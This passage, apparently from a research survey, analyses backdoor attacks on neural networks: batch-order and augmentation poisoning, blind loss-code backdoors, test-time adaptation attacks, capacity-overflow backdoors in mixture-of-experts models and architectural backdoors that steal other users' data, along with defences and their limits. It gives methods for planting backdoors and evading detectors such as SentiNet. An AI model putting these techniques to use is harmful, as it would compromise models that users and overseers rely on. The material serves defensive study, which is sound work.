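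The gradient for a batch is the average of its pictures' gradients, and very different batches can have similar averages. Suppose a network has only two weights and a batch of triggered, relabelled pictures would give the gradient (2, 1). If two genuine pictures have the gradients (5, 0) and (−1, 2), their average is also (2, 1). Training on that pair moves the weights exactly as the poisoned batch would, although neither picture carries a trigger.

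*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) introduced batch-order backdooring. The attacker computes the gradient of a poisoned batch, searches random batches of genuine images for one with a similar gradient, and has the network train on that batch. The attack code could sit in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the software that samples the data. A white-box attacker can compute the victim network's error directly, while a black-box attacker trains a substitute network on the same batches and uses its gradients instead.

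The name is slightly misleading, because order alone does much less than the choice of pictures. Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and let L_j be the error on batch j. Over one pass through N batches, starting from weights θ, the total change in the weights is approximately

−η Σ_j ∇L_j(θ) + η² Σ_j Σ_(k<j) ∇∇L_j(θ) ∇L_k(θ).

The first sum is the same in any order, so an attacker who uses every picture exactly once can influence only the η² term. The backdoor experiments use what Shumailov and colleagues call batch replacement, which also changes the first sum because some pictures can appear more than once and others not at all.

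The paper's description of the attack doesn't make clear whether it adds anything else. In the version that worked best, up to 30% of an attack batch consists of ordinary pictures, and the attacker chooses the rest. The paper writes the chosen pictures in the same notation it uses elsewhere for poisoned data, but its formal statement of the search restricts them to the training set. The network therefore sees only extra copies of genuine pictures. An attacker who controls the data loader could feed in triggered pictures instead, but a defender who logged what the loader delivered would find them.

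### How well it worked

Shumailov and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs (passes through the data) and then attacked them. They tried two large triggers, a flag-like pattern over the whole picture and nine white lines over its top part. The table shows how often the networks gave triggered pictures the target label. With ten classes, random guessing would do this about 10% of the time.

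| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success, batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches, no attack | 79.6–81.7% | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary poisoning with triggered pictures | 73.3–80.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Flag, white-box | 78.5–83.0% | 91.0% | 77.1% | 69.5% |
| Flag, black-box | 80.2–83.4% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 68.1% |
| White lines, white-box | 78.0–82.9% | 33.9% | 25.0% | 21.8% |
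| White lines, black-box | 80.8–82.6% | 17.6% | 16.6% | 16.2% |

The attack lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.6 points compared with random batches of the same size, and most attacked networks lost less than that or slightly beat the baseline. Most networks learned the trigger after three to five attack batches, or about 100 to 160 images at a batch size of 32.

The triggers were far less reliable than ordinary ones. The flag's success rates varied between target classes with a standard deviation of 13 to 23 points, and the white lines barely beat chance in the black-box version. The black-box attack made networks misclassify about 80% of pictures with the flag, but only 49% to 68% of those pictures received the target label. Shumailov and colleagues interpret the method as controlling which mistake a network makes on pictures far from its training data. That is a weaker ability than making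 a network misread an otherwise ordinary picture because of a small sticker.

The theory behind the attack does not fully cover these experiments either. Shumailov and colleagues argue that genuine batches can approximate any poisoned gradient if the gradients vary in every direction. That condition fails here because the gradients of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can span at most 50,000 directions, and a VGG-16 has millions of weights. The attacker can therefore expect only a partial match, and trying more than about a hundred candidate batches improved the match very little.

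Reordering training data lowers accuracy more reliably than it plants backdoors. On CIFAR-10, changing the order of whole batches cut a ResNet's test accuracy from 90.5% to about 79%, and rearranging images between batches cut it to between 26% and 31%. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) supports this result with a theoretical analysis of training in an order chosen by an adversary. It does not address backdoors, and nobody seems to have published an independent reproduction of the backdoor result.

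### Poison that exists only during training

*Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to data augmentation code, which randomly flips, crops and rotates pictures during training. Many developers use other people's code for this. In one attack, the code applies a chosen transformation to some pictures and changes their labels. With a 45-degree rotation as the trigger, a CIFAR-10 network misclassified 100% of rotated pictures as the target class. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 94.7%, compared with 94.4% without the attack.

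Another attack by Rance and colleagues changes no labels. It chooses the settings of a standard augmentation method so that the altered pictures give a gradient like that of a poisoned batch. Every picture looks like a normal product of augmentation. Adjusting continuous settings is more efficient than searching through random batches, and they report that this attack performs significantly better than batch-order backdooring. Two of them also worked on batch-order backdooring, so the comparison is not independent.

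Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, targeted the code that computes the loss, the number measuring the network's error that training tries to reduce. The compromised code makes triggered copies of the pictures in the current batch, gives them the attacker's label, and measures the network's error on them. It then returns a weighted sum,

ℓ = α₀ℓ_main + α₁ℓ_backdoor + α₂ℓ_evasion,

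where ℓ_main is the ordinary loss and ℓ_evasion is an optional penalty for behaviour that a defence might notice. Training on this sum teaches the network both tasks. The triggered copies exist only in memory, so the dataset on disk never changes.

The attack is blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished network. They cannot tune the loss weights α by trial and error, so the code balances the losses automatically during training.

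Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested their attack on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. The target class was "hen". A network trained from scratch had a clean accuracy of 65.3% with or without the backdoor, and a nine-pixel trigger worked 99% of the time. They also fine-tuned a network that started at 69.1%. Its clean accuracy was 68.9% with a single-pixel trigger and 68.7% with a toy in the scene as the trigger. Both triggers worked 99% of the time. These results are much stronger than those for batch-order backdooring, probably because the network here trains on triggered pictures.

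The backdoor need not have a single target class. In another experiment, a network counted the faces in a photograph, but when one pixel was switched off it used the same output labels to identify four particular people. It identified them with 62% accuracy, and the backdoor reduced its face-counting accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.9%. Detectors that look for one infected class among many clean ones are not designed for backdoors of this kind.

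### What activation detectors could still see

A defender might record the activations of every image the network processes in training, instead of those of the stored images. This would work against augmentation code that alters and relabels images, since the altered images and their false labels both pass through the training program. It cannot help against black-box batch-order backdooring, because the victim's network processes no triggered images until after deployment.

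With a blind backdoor, the record would contain the poisoned images, but perhaps too many of them for a detector to identify correctly. Suppose the malicious code makes triggered copies of a tenth of each ImageNet batch and labels them all "hen". In one epoch, the copies would outnumber the genuine hens by about 100 to 1, so a detector that treats the smaller group as poisoned would discard the genuine hens. The malicious code also runs inside the training program, so it might be able to keep its copies out of the record.

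Screening inputs after deployment is more promising, because an attacker still has to present a trigger to use the backdoor. A blind backdoor trains the network on triggered images with the target label, just as ordinary poisoning does, so the usual reasons for expecting triggered inputs to have unusual activations still apply. If the defender can establish that the training set is clean, it also provides a far larger trusted reference set than the handful of images per class that most screening methods assume.

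It is less clear whether outlier detection would catch batch-order backdoors. The network never trained on the trigger, only on genuine pictures whose gradients roughly matched the one the attacker wanted, so it may not have learned a strong signal for the trigger. But the triggers in those experiments cover so much of the picture that the activations they produce might be unusual even in a clean network.

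Shumailov and colleagues ran no activation detectors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test outlier detection on activations either, but they did test SentiNet, which looks for the region of an image that determines the prediction and checks whether pasting that region onto other images changes their labels too. They added a penalty that made the network appear to focus on the same regions with and without the trigger. SentiNet then missed the backdoor, which still worked more than 99% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.3 points.

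They state that an attacker could evade activation detectors just as easily with a penalty that makes triggered and clean activations similar, but report no experiment. The claim is plausible, since attackers who control training have matched activations this way. However, those attackers could check their results and adjust the penalty, whereas a blind attacker has to get it right in advance for a network they have never seen.

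### Checking the order and the code

The natural defence against batch-order attacks is to prevent potential attackers from choosing the batches. Shumailov and colleagues end their paper by asking developers to show where the randomness in their batches came from. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes doing this by computing a seed from the dataset and feeding it into a public pseudorandom generator, which fixes the order of the images and the starting weights. Anyone with the dataset can recompute the order, and the attacker can't change it after seeing the gradients.

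If an attacker picks the best of 300 candidate batches, about one batch in 300 in a random order will be as good a match by chance, or roughly five per epoch at a batch size of 32. But these are scattered among more than 1,500 batches that move the weights in other directions. The networks trained on random batches gave triggered pictures the target label no more often than chance.

A log of which pictures were in each batch is weaker evidence than a fixed order. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) uses the principle behind batch-order attacks to forge such logs, by finding different pictures that produce almost the same update to the weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a model has been retrained without certain data, guards against this with verifiable random functions, whose outputs anyone can check but nobody can control.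 These functions do not prevent someone from swapping two pictures with nearly identical gradients, so the system also looks for suspiciously similar pictures.

Ordinary coding mistakes suggest that few people now check the order of their training data. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) reports a search of public code on GitHub that found about 10,800 files that shuffle the data before dividing it into batches, and 290 that divide it first, so that the same images stay together and only the order of the batches changes.

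Verified ordering does not stop a blind backdoor, which works with any order. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking the computational graph, the record of every operation from the input to the loss. Computing the loss on copies of the images with the trigger added requires an extra pass through the network, which appears as extra branches in the graph. An expert inspects and signs the correct graph once, and the training program compares it with the actual graph at every step, because attacking only some steps can be enough to plant the backdoor. The check assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code. It would probably miss a batch-order attack, which performs the normal computation on unmodified images.

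Code review is simpler, but the tests in three popular libraries that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. Rance and colleagues also suggest reading augmentation code and checking the labels it produces. One version of their attack hides the backdoor in the weights of an image-generating network. Reading the code would not expose this version, but inspecting the network's images could.

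Repeating the training elsewhere could in principle catch tampering with the data order or the training code. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) fixes the starting weights and the batches with shared randomness, and controls the small rounding differences between chips that would otherwise make two honest runs diverge. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) describe a statistical method in which the client sends some stretches of training to several cloud providers and looks for a provider whose updated network differs too much from the others. When half of the providers each planted their own backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious providers.

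The tests by Jia and colleagues include patch triggers, image warping and Qi and colleagues' adaptive blend, but not batch-order backdooring, which they mention only in a footnote. This attack may be a hard case for their method, which has to tolerate variation in data order because honest providers also order their data differently. The method also assumes that malicious providers do not collude or plant identical backdoors. Compromised code in a widely used library could break that assumption without collusion, since every provider that installed it would produce the same backdoor.

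## Models whose predictions depend on the rest of the batch

Every detector described so far assumes that a picture's activations are the same whatever else is in the batch. This is true of most image classifiers after deployment, apart from tiny rounding differences. In some networks, however, the activations are a function R(x, B) of both the picture x and the batch B, so a picture's score in one batch may not hold in another.

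A model's prediction for one input can depend on the rest of the batch because of normalisation, limits on how much each part of the network processes, or connections that copy data between users.

### One channel of a batch-normalised network

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed rescaling each activation during training so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the batch. For a value x in one channel, the layer computes

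x̂ = (x − μ_B) / √(σ_B² + c)

where μ_B and σ_B² are the channel's mean and variance over the current batch, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The layer then outputs γx̂ + β, with γ and β learned in training.

Suppose a batch of six pictures has the values −1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1 in one channel. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so a victim's picture with the value 1 keeps that value after normalisation. If an attacker adds two pictures with the value 6, the mean rises to 12/8 = 1.5 and the variance to 78/8 − 1.5² = 7.5. The victim's value becomes (1 − 1.5)/√7.5, or about −0.18. Many networks replace negative values with zero at the next step, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 the victim's value would go from 1 to 0 even though nobody altered the picture.

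The attacker's own pictures normalise to only 1.64 because the two added values inflate the variance that the layer divides by, which is the masking effect again. With a quarter of the batch, the attacker cannot get a normalised value above √3, or about 1.73, however extreme the original values are. The clean pictures, however, lose information. If the added values were 600 instead of 6, the clean values of 1 and −1 would normalise to −0.57 and −0.58, which the channel would hardly distinguish.

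Ordinary inference does not have this problem. Ioffe and Szegedy called dependence on the batch "neither necessary nor desirable during inference" and replaced the batch's mean and variance with averages collected in training. With a stored mean of 0 and variance of 1, the victim's 1.0 stays at 1.0 whatever else is in the batch.

PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* does the same by default when the network is in evaluation mode. It uses the current batch's statistics if the developer has turned off the stored averages or the network is still in training mode. A configuration mistake could therefore give a service this weakness.

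### Attacks on test-time adaptation

Some services use live statistics on purpose, because fog, blur or a different camera can shift a network's activations and make it less accurate. If fog added 2 to every value in the channel above, the victim's 1.0 would become 3.0 under the stored statistics but stay at 1.0 under the statistics of a batch of foggy pictures. Test-time adaptation therefore recomputes the statistics on each incoming batch. Many versions also adjust some of the network's weights after each batch, usually to make its predictions more confident, so one batch can affect the next.

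Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) published the first attack on this in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. In each trial they took a batch of 200 pictures, chose one as the victim, and picked a wrong label for it at random. The attacker could not change the victim but could add malicious pictures to the batch, designed with full knowledge of the network and the other pictures. On ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificial corruptions, ten malicious pictures gave the victim the chosen label in 93% to 99% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, ten worked in about a quarter of trials and forty worked in 83% to 93%.

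This attack uses no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) adds a trigger. The attacker starts with a clean, publicly available network and never changes its training data or weights. Instead, the attacker sends the service slightly altered pictures, optimised so that their influence on the shared statistics pushes any picture with the trigger towards the target class and leaves other predictions mostly unchanged. Other users can supply the triggered pictures, for example by photographing an object on which the attacker has stuck a patch. The attacker doesn't see those users' pictures or know which adaptation method the service uses.

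Unlike an ordinary backdoor attack, this one requires the attacker to control only test data, and its effect depends on the attacker's images being in the same batch as the victim's.

Nguyen and Nguyen tested the attack on three corrupted datasets with five adaptation methods. The attacker supplied half of each batch of 200. The table shows the range of attack success rates across the five methods.

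| Dataset | Trigger | Success without the attack | Success with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | faint wave pattern | 2.9–3.1% | 89.6–95.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | corner patches | 2.8–3.6% | 79.3–93.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | faint wave pattern | about 0.1% | 66.9–81.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | corner patches | 0.8–1.0% | 88.0–93.5% |
| ImageNet-C | faint wave pattern | at most 0.1% | 95.2–97.0% |
| ImageNet-C | corner patches | about 0.1% | 88.5–92.5% |

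Half the batch is a lot for one attacker to control in a service with many users. When the share varied at random between 10% and 50%, the average success rate fell to about 60%. It fell to about 38% when most batches were near the low end. Wu and colleagues needed far fewer pictures on ImageNet-C, but their attacker could see the rest of the batch and, in the main tests, could alter the malicious pictures without limit. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker could change each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels.

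### Defending the shared statistics

Wu and colleagues tried mixing the two kinds of statistics,

μ = τμ_s + (1 − τ)μ_B  and  σ² = τσ_s² + (1 − τ)σ_B²,

where μ_s and σ_s² are the stored values. With τ = 0.6, the channel in the example would have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 3.6, and the victim's value would normalise to 0.21 instead of −0.18. This weight lowered the attack's success on ImageNet-C with little loss of accuracy on corrupted pictures. Using it with a network trained to resist adversarial changes cut the success rate of 20 malicious pictures to about 20%. They stress that a larger number of malicious pictures could still succeed.

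Nguyen and Nguyen tested their attack against several other defences. Some adaptation methods ignore pictures with uncertain predictions, which did not help because the network was more confident about the attacker's pictures than about clean ones. Using the median instead of the mean left the success rate at 72% to 84% on CIFAR-10-C. This was a hard test, because a median is reliable only while the attacker supplies less than half of the values, and here the attacker supplied exactly half. Averaging the network's weights over many updates worked best, cutting the success rate to about 13%, but the rate rose to about 41% when the attacker also blurred, cropped or flipped the malicious pictures.

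Nobody seems to have tested activation detectors against this attack. Nguyen and Nguyen measured its stealth by the confidence of the network's predictions and their stability under small changes to the picture. They list feature-level anomaly detection among the monitors they did not try. A training-set filter would have nothing to find, since the training set is clean. Screening might detect the attack, because the triggered pictures end up with activations that lead to the wrong class.

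The choice of baseline is difficult, though. If the defender uses activations recorded from trusted pictures in a separate clean batch, the attacker's influence on the statistics would shift the activations of every picture in the live batch relative to that baseline, and so would ordinary fog. If the defender uses the live batch as the baseline, the attacker controls half of the pool, the fraction at which the 2018 filter's scores begin to reverse.

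### Capacity limits in mixture-of-experts models

A network can depend on the batch without normalising over it. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. In a mixture-of-experts version, some layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only one or two of them. This makes a large network cheaper to run. To keep one expert from getting most of the work, many designs limit how many tokens each expert processes in one pass. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Overflow*, give the limit as

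C = ⌊(N/E) × c_f⌋

where N is the number of tokens in the batch, E is the number of experts, c_f is a setting called the capacity factor, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Tokens above the limit skip the layer and continue unchanged.

Whether an expert processes a token can therefore depend on how many tokens other pictures send to that expert. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, used this dependence in a small proof of concept, where one user's inputs changed the predictions for other users in the same batch. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) showed that an attacker could also use it to recover another user's prompt from a language model, although the number of queries needed grows with the vocabulary size and the square of the prompt's length.

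Zou and colleagues used the limit to switch a backdoor on and off. Their attacker publishes a pretrained network with an ordinary backdoor in an early layer and, in a later layer, experts trained to cancel its effect. The cancellation works only if those experts process nearly all of their tokens, so the backdoor takes effect when many tokens skip the layer. A triggered image can get the correct label in a small batch and the attacker's label in a large one. In their example, a car's cameras take more frames at high speed, so the system misclassifies a stop sign only when it is processing many frames.

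A larger batch doesn't cause overflow by itself, because each expert's limit grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches gives 196 tokens, so a batch of 32 has 6,272 tokens and a batch of 128 has 25,088. With eight experts, an even share is 784 tokens per expert for the smaller batch and 3,136 for the larger. At a capacity factor of 0.8, the limits would be 627 and 2,508 tokens, or about 80% of the even share in both cases.

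The attack therefore also relies on code that the attacker supplies with the network. This code lowers the capacity factor from about 0.8 for batches of up to 32 pictures to about 0.3 for batches of 128, where the limit becomes 940 tokens, or 30% of the even share. It also reorders the tokens so that those the router is most confident about are the first to lose their places.

An experiment by Zou and colleagues supports this reading. Using the 100-class subset of ImageNet, they fixed the batch size at 64 and varied only the capacity factor and the order. With a factor of 0.3 and the attacker's order, the trigger worked 87.0% of the time on one network design and 83.6% on the other, the same rates they report for batches of 128. The capacity factor therefore switches the backdoor on, and batch size matters because the supplied code uses it to choose the factor.

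The supplier has a plausible excuse for lowering the factor. V-MoE, the design that Zou and colleagues attack most successfully, has a published inference mode that keeps its accuracy while processing only 15% to 30% of a picture's patches. That mode skips the least important tokens, while the attacker's code drops the most important ones first. A reviewer who read the code might notice the difference. The order also matters a lot to the attack. With the standard order and the same factor of 0.3, the trigger worked 69.4% of the time on V-MoE and 42.0% on Swin-MoE, the other design.

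### What the capacity experiments tested

Zou and colleagues attacked both designs on the ImageNet subset and GTSRB. The table shows how often the trigger worked in small batches, where the backdoor is dormant, and in batches of 128. The last two columns show the results of activation clustering, which splits a class's activations into two groups.

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy (without the attack) | Attack success, up to 32 pictures | Attack success, 128 pictures | Silhouette score | Cluster purity |
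|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-MoE, ImageNet subset | 74.7% (76.0%) | 8.9% | 87.0% | 0.124 | 0.748 |
| V-MoE, GTSRB | 87.6% (88.3%) | 8.4% | 81.6% | 0.133 | 0.771 |
| Swin-MoE, ImageNet subset | 82.3% (83.3%) | 3.1% | 83.6% | 0.166 | 0.736 |
| Swin-MoE, GTSRB | 95.0% (95.6%) | 8.5% | 76.1% | 0.258 | 0.722 |

The attack works as a switch, with a gap of at least 67 percentage points in every row, and it lowers clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The evidence that the attack evades activation clustering is much weaker.

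Zou and colleagues counted a network as detected if its silhouette score was above 0.15 and its purity was above 0.75. No network passed both thresholds, but three of the four passed one, and the fourth missed the purity threshold by 0.002. If the thresholds had been 0.12 and 0.72, all four would have counted as detected. Zou and colleagues report no scores for the same networks without the attack, so it is unclear whether these values are normal. Xiang and colleagues' tests suggest they could be, since some clean classes in those tests must have had silhouette scores of about 0.5.

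Purity normally means the share of pictures that belong to the majority type in their cluster, here clean or triggered. A defender could not calculate it in a real audit, because they would not know which pictures carry the trigger. They would not have triggered pictures either, because the supplier keeps the training data. In both respects the test was easier for the detector than a real audit would be.

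The main limitation is that Zou and colleagues ran all their defences on batches of 32 with a capacity factor of 1.05, where the backdoor is dormant. They chose these settings because auditors usually work with small batches, and the result shows that auditors can miss the backdoor with such batches. But a trigger that rarely changes the label under these settings also has little effect for a detector to find. For example, the input screener STRIP had a detection rate of 3.5% to 9.0%, below the 10% threshold, as one would expect when the trigger is not working.

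The experiments include no detector results for batches of 128, or for the low capacity factor at any batch size. Under those conditions the network has to give most triggered pictures a high score for the target class, so the usual reasons for expecting separate activations apply. But clean pictures also lose tokens, which could spread out their activations and make the triggered pictures harder to detect. The experiments therefore show that auditors tested the network in the wrong state. They do not show whether activation clustering would work in the right one.

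### Wiring that mixes users' data

In the capacity attack, the picture with the trigger gets the wrong label. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors that let one user's input affect another user's result. The attacker edits the network's computational graph, the list of operations that the server carries out. The added operations check the attacker's input for a trigger and, if it is present, move data between positions in the batch.

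Küchler and colleagues describe three versions of the attack. A "set" attack replaces the victim's output with one the attacker controls, a "get" attack copies the victim's output to the attacker, and a "steer" attack pushes the victim's internal activations in a direction the attacker chooses. They demonstrated the attacks on language models and state that the attacks also apply to vision models. In an image classifier, a set attack could label one user's clean stop sign "speed limit" because another user's image in the same batch contained the trigger.

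The set and get attacks work whenever the added operations detect the trigger, because they copy data directly. Steering is less reliable. In one test, the attacker tried to make three models repeat the victim's prompt so that the attacker could read it. This worked on 88% to 100% of the test prompts at the best layer, but on only 7% at another layer in one model. The set and get attacks together added only 19 operations to a model that had more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file.

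An activation detector is poorly suited to this attack. In Küchler and colleagues' published example, the added operations copy the final scores, so the backdoor does not change the activations of any earlier layer. A detector on a late hidden layer would record the activations of a normal stop sign in the victim's position, and only the label would be wrong. The attacker's picture might not stand out either. Ordinary backdoors leave a trace because training amplifies the trigger, but here the attacker writes the response to the trigger into the graph without training on triggered pictures.

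The attacker usually cannot choose who shares a batch, which makes it hard to target a particular person. Küchler and colleagues consider untargeted attacks a more realistic danger, along with third parties converting models to other formats and redistributing them. They assume that the server works correctly and that the attacker has changed only the model.

### Proving that users cannot affect one another

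Küchler and colleagues also built a checker that examines the graph before deployment to prove non-interference. This property means that each user's output depends only on that user's input.

The checker gives every user in the batch a number and attaches it to all of that user's input values. It then goes through the graph one operation at a time and works out whose data could have influenced each result. To save memory and computation, it stores only the lowest and highest user numbers for each value instead of a full list. A value that depends only on user 2 has the label (2, 2). If an operation adds a value from user 1 to a value from user 3, the result has the label (1, 3). The two numbers differ, so the value contains data from more than one user. Fixed weights have a neutral label that leaves the others unchanged.

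Later operations can only lower the first number or raise the second, so a mixed value can never appear unmixed again. The network passes if both numbers in each output's label are that output's own user number. A batch mean calculated from live data would have the label (1, n) in a batch of n users, so live batch normalisation would fail this test, and normalisation with stored averages would pass.

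They ran the checker on 1,680 model files from the ONNX Community collection on Hugging Face, a public model repository. It proved 361 free of leaks between users, found leaks in 269, and did neither for the remaining 1,050. The checker needs fixed tensor sizes and a rule for every operation in the graph, and some models do not process batches at all. Checking even the largest models took less than 30 minutes on an ordinary processor, and each model configuration needs checking only once.

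The 269 leaks appear to be accidental. They all come from an operation that converts activations to 8-bit integers to save computation. The operation finds the smallest and largest values in the whole batch and divides the range between them into 255 steps. For example, if the values run from 0 to 2.55, each step is 0.01 and a victim's value of 0.17 is unchanged. If another user's picture produces a value of 25.5, each step becomes 0.1 and the victim's value is rounded to 0.2. Küchler and colleagues think this would be difficult to exploit, but the leaks show that networks in public use can violate the assumption that a picture's activations depend only on that picture, even when nobody has attacked them.

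A proof of non-interference does not show that a network is safe. A network with an ordinary patch backdoor passes the check, because a picture with the patch affects only its own label. The checker also does not cover timing and other side channels. Each proof holds only for the input sizes checked, so a proof for batches of 32 would not cover batches of 128. This matters for the capacity attack, which depends on the network behaving differently at different batch sizes.

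### Auditing the network that will actually run

Zou and colleagues recommend that auditors vary the batch size and the capacity settings, including settings that cause overflow. The most important configuration to test is the one the service will use, with the same dispatch code, because an attacker can choose any batch size as the threshold. If an auditor tests batches of 1, 32 and 64 and the service runs batches of 128, the audit may never activate the backdoor.

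A defender could also remove the dependence instead of testing for it. Fixing the capacity factor at 1.05 for every batch size should keep this particular backdoor dormant, since the trigger worked less than 5% of the time at that factor on all four networks, but it takes more computation than using a lower factor. For batch normalisation, the equivalent step is to use stored averages, which gives up the benefit of adaptation. Processing each user's pictures in separate batches would stop one user from influencing another, but it would not stop the capacity attack, because a single user could submit a large batch.

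Where the dependence has to stay, a defender can measure it by running the same picture alone and in company. Let B be the live batch and B₀ a small batch containing the picture and nothing the attacker could have chosen. The relative change in activations is

D(x) = ‖R(x, B) − R(x, B₀)‖ / ‖R(x, B₀)‖

and a large value means that the rest of the batch has had a large influence on the picture. In the channel example, the victim's value changes from 1.0 to −0.18. With the capacity attack, a triggered picture processed alone would usually keep its correct label, and the same picture in a batch of 128 would usually get the attacker's. Unlike an outlier score, this comparison doesn't require poisoned pictures to be a minority of the batch.

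With live batch normalisation, a channel with a single value always normalises to zero, because the value is its own mean, so the picture has to be processed alongside trusted ones for the comparison. If the trusted pictures were taken in clear weather and the live batch in fog, every picture would show a large change even without an attack. Using random batches from the same stream instead wouldn't solve this, because they would contain about the same share of the attacker's pictures.

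The comparison also needs a numerical tolerance. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results, and batching changes the order. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how much the rest of the batch affected the text produced by two language models, one of them a mixture-of-experts model, with no attacker involved. In a first run with five different batches, the mixture-of-experts model produced four different answers to the same prompt and the other model produced two. In repeated runs, they produced two and one. A tolerance set from a single run might therefore be too high or too low.

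Checking only whether activations change by more than a set tolerance can miss a change of label. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered image classifiers so that a chosen picture lay almost exactly on the boundary between two labels. Rounding differences between two types of graphics processor were enough to change the label, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most of their tests. The change in activations can be tiny in such a case, so the defender should compare labels as well.

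Randomly changing the batch size did not reliably prevent this attack. Depending on the network and the hardware, the success rate stayed near 100%, fell to about 50% or 20%, or dropped almost to zero. One step of further training on clean data removed most of these backdoors, leaving a success rate of about 6% on a vision transformer and less than 1% on the two other designs.

Running every picture twice would roughly double the compute needed for inference, and small second batches would lose much of the efficiency of batching. A service could instead repeat a random sample. Repeating 1% of pictures would probably expose an attack on hundreds of pictures but miss most attacks on a single one. Before deployment, comparing the two runs can show that a network's predictions depend on the batch, but it can reveal a backdoor only if a test picture happens to carry the trigger.

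## Detectors that do not take their baseline from the suspect data

A defender can stop an attacker from shifting a detector's average by computing its statistics in advance from a trusted reference set. Other detectors change how the network trains, or measure something other than where an image's activations lie.

### The batch of 64 with a trusted mean

Let μ₀ and Σ₀ be the mean and covariance matrix of the activations of trusted pictures. The score of a picture x is then

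τ₀(x) = (R(x) − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (R(x) − μ₀),

its squared distance from the trusted mean in whitened units. Unless the network itself depends on the batch, no other picture in the batch affects this score.

In the earlier example, 40 of the 64 pictures in a batch carried a trigger. The squared distance from the batch's own mean was 0.39|Δ|² for clean pictures and 0.14|Δ|² for triggered ones, so the service rejected clean pictures first. The squared distance from the trusted mean is 0 for clean pictures and |Δ|² for triggered ones, however many triggered pictures the batch contains. Rejecting the 16 highest scores removes 16 triggered pictures but leaves the other 24, so the defender should reject every picture above a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of trusted pictures exceed.

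Suppose the two groups are 6 standard deviations apart and the defender measures distance only along Δ. The threshold then nearly always catches all 40 triggered pictures, and it rejects a clean picture in about one batch in five. In practice the defender doesn't know Δ and must add up the deviations in every direction, which makes triggered pictures harder to tell from clean ones. With 50 activations, the average score is 50 for clean pictures and 86 for triggered ones, and the same rule catches about 29 of the 40. With 512 activations it catches about 5.

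A possible remedy is to take the direction from the batch but measure deviations from the trusted mean μ₀. Centring the batch on μ₀ instead of its own mean changes the extra variance along Δ from ε(1−ε)|Δ|² to ε|Δ|², which keeps growing as the poisoned fraction ε rises to 1. In the example this variance is 22.5, well above the 14.7 that chance alone can produce in a batch of 64 with 512 activations. Like the earlier figures for this batch, these are derived algebraically rather than measured in experiments.

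### What a trusted set costs

The calculation assumes that the trusted set is clean. If a share c of it carries the trigger, the trusted mean moves by c|Δ| towards the mean of the triggered pictures, and the variance along Δ grows by c(1−c)|Δ|². If the clean and triggered groups are 6 standard deviations apart, 1% contamination reduces the whitened distance to the triggered pictures from 6 to 5.1, and 10% reduces it to 2.6.

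Detectors that train a network on the trusted pictures can be far more sensitive to poisoned pictures among them. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes one that uses 1,000 trusted pictures and became ineffective when ten of them were poisoned. Beatrix tolerated a much higher share of poisoned pictures, probably because it relies on medians.

The trusted pictures also have to resemble the data under inspection. Pan and colleagues ran their detector on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger in 5% of the pictures. With trusted pictures from CIFAR-10 itself, it caught 99.5% of the poison and flagged 0.55% of the clean pictures. With trusted pictures from STL-10, another collection of everyday photographs, it caught 87.3% of the poison and flagged 3.21% of the clean pictures. With German road signs as the trusted pictures, it flagged every clean picture and none of the poisoned ones.

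Defenders can take the trusted pictures themselves or get them from a reliable source. Researchers have also proposed extracting a clean subset from the suspect data, but the baseline then depends on that data. For screening, the trusted pictures must also match the images the cameras produce later.

### Confusion training

Trusted pictures can also control what a network learns. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, point out that most detectors train on the poisoned data in the ordinary way and depend on the poison standing out afterwards. The defender runs the training, however, and can choose a procedure that makes it stand out. Their method, confusion training, works as follows:

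1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way, so that it learns the backdoor.
2. Use this network to label a small trusted set. The labels needn't be perfect.
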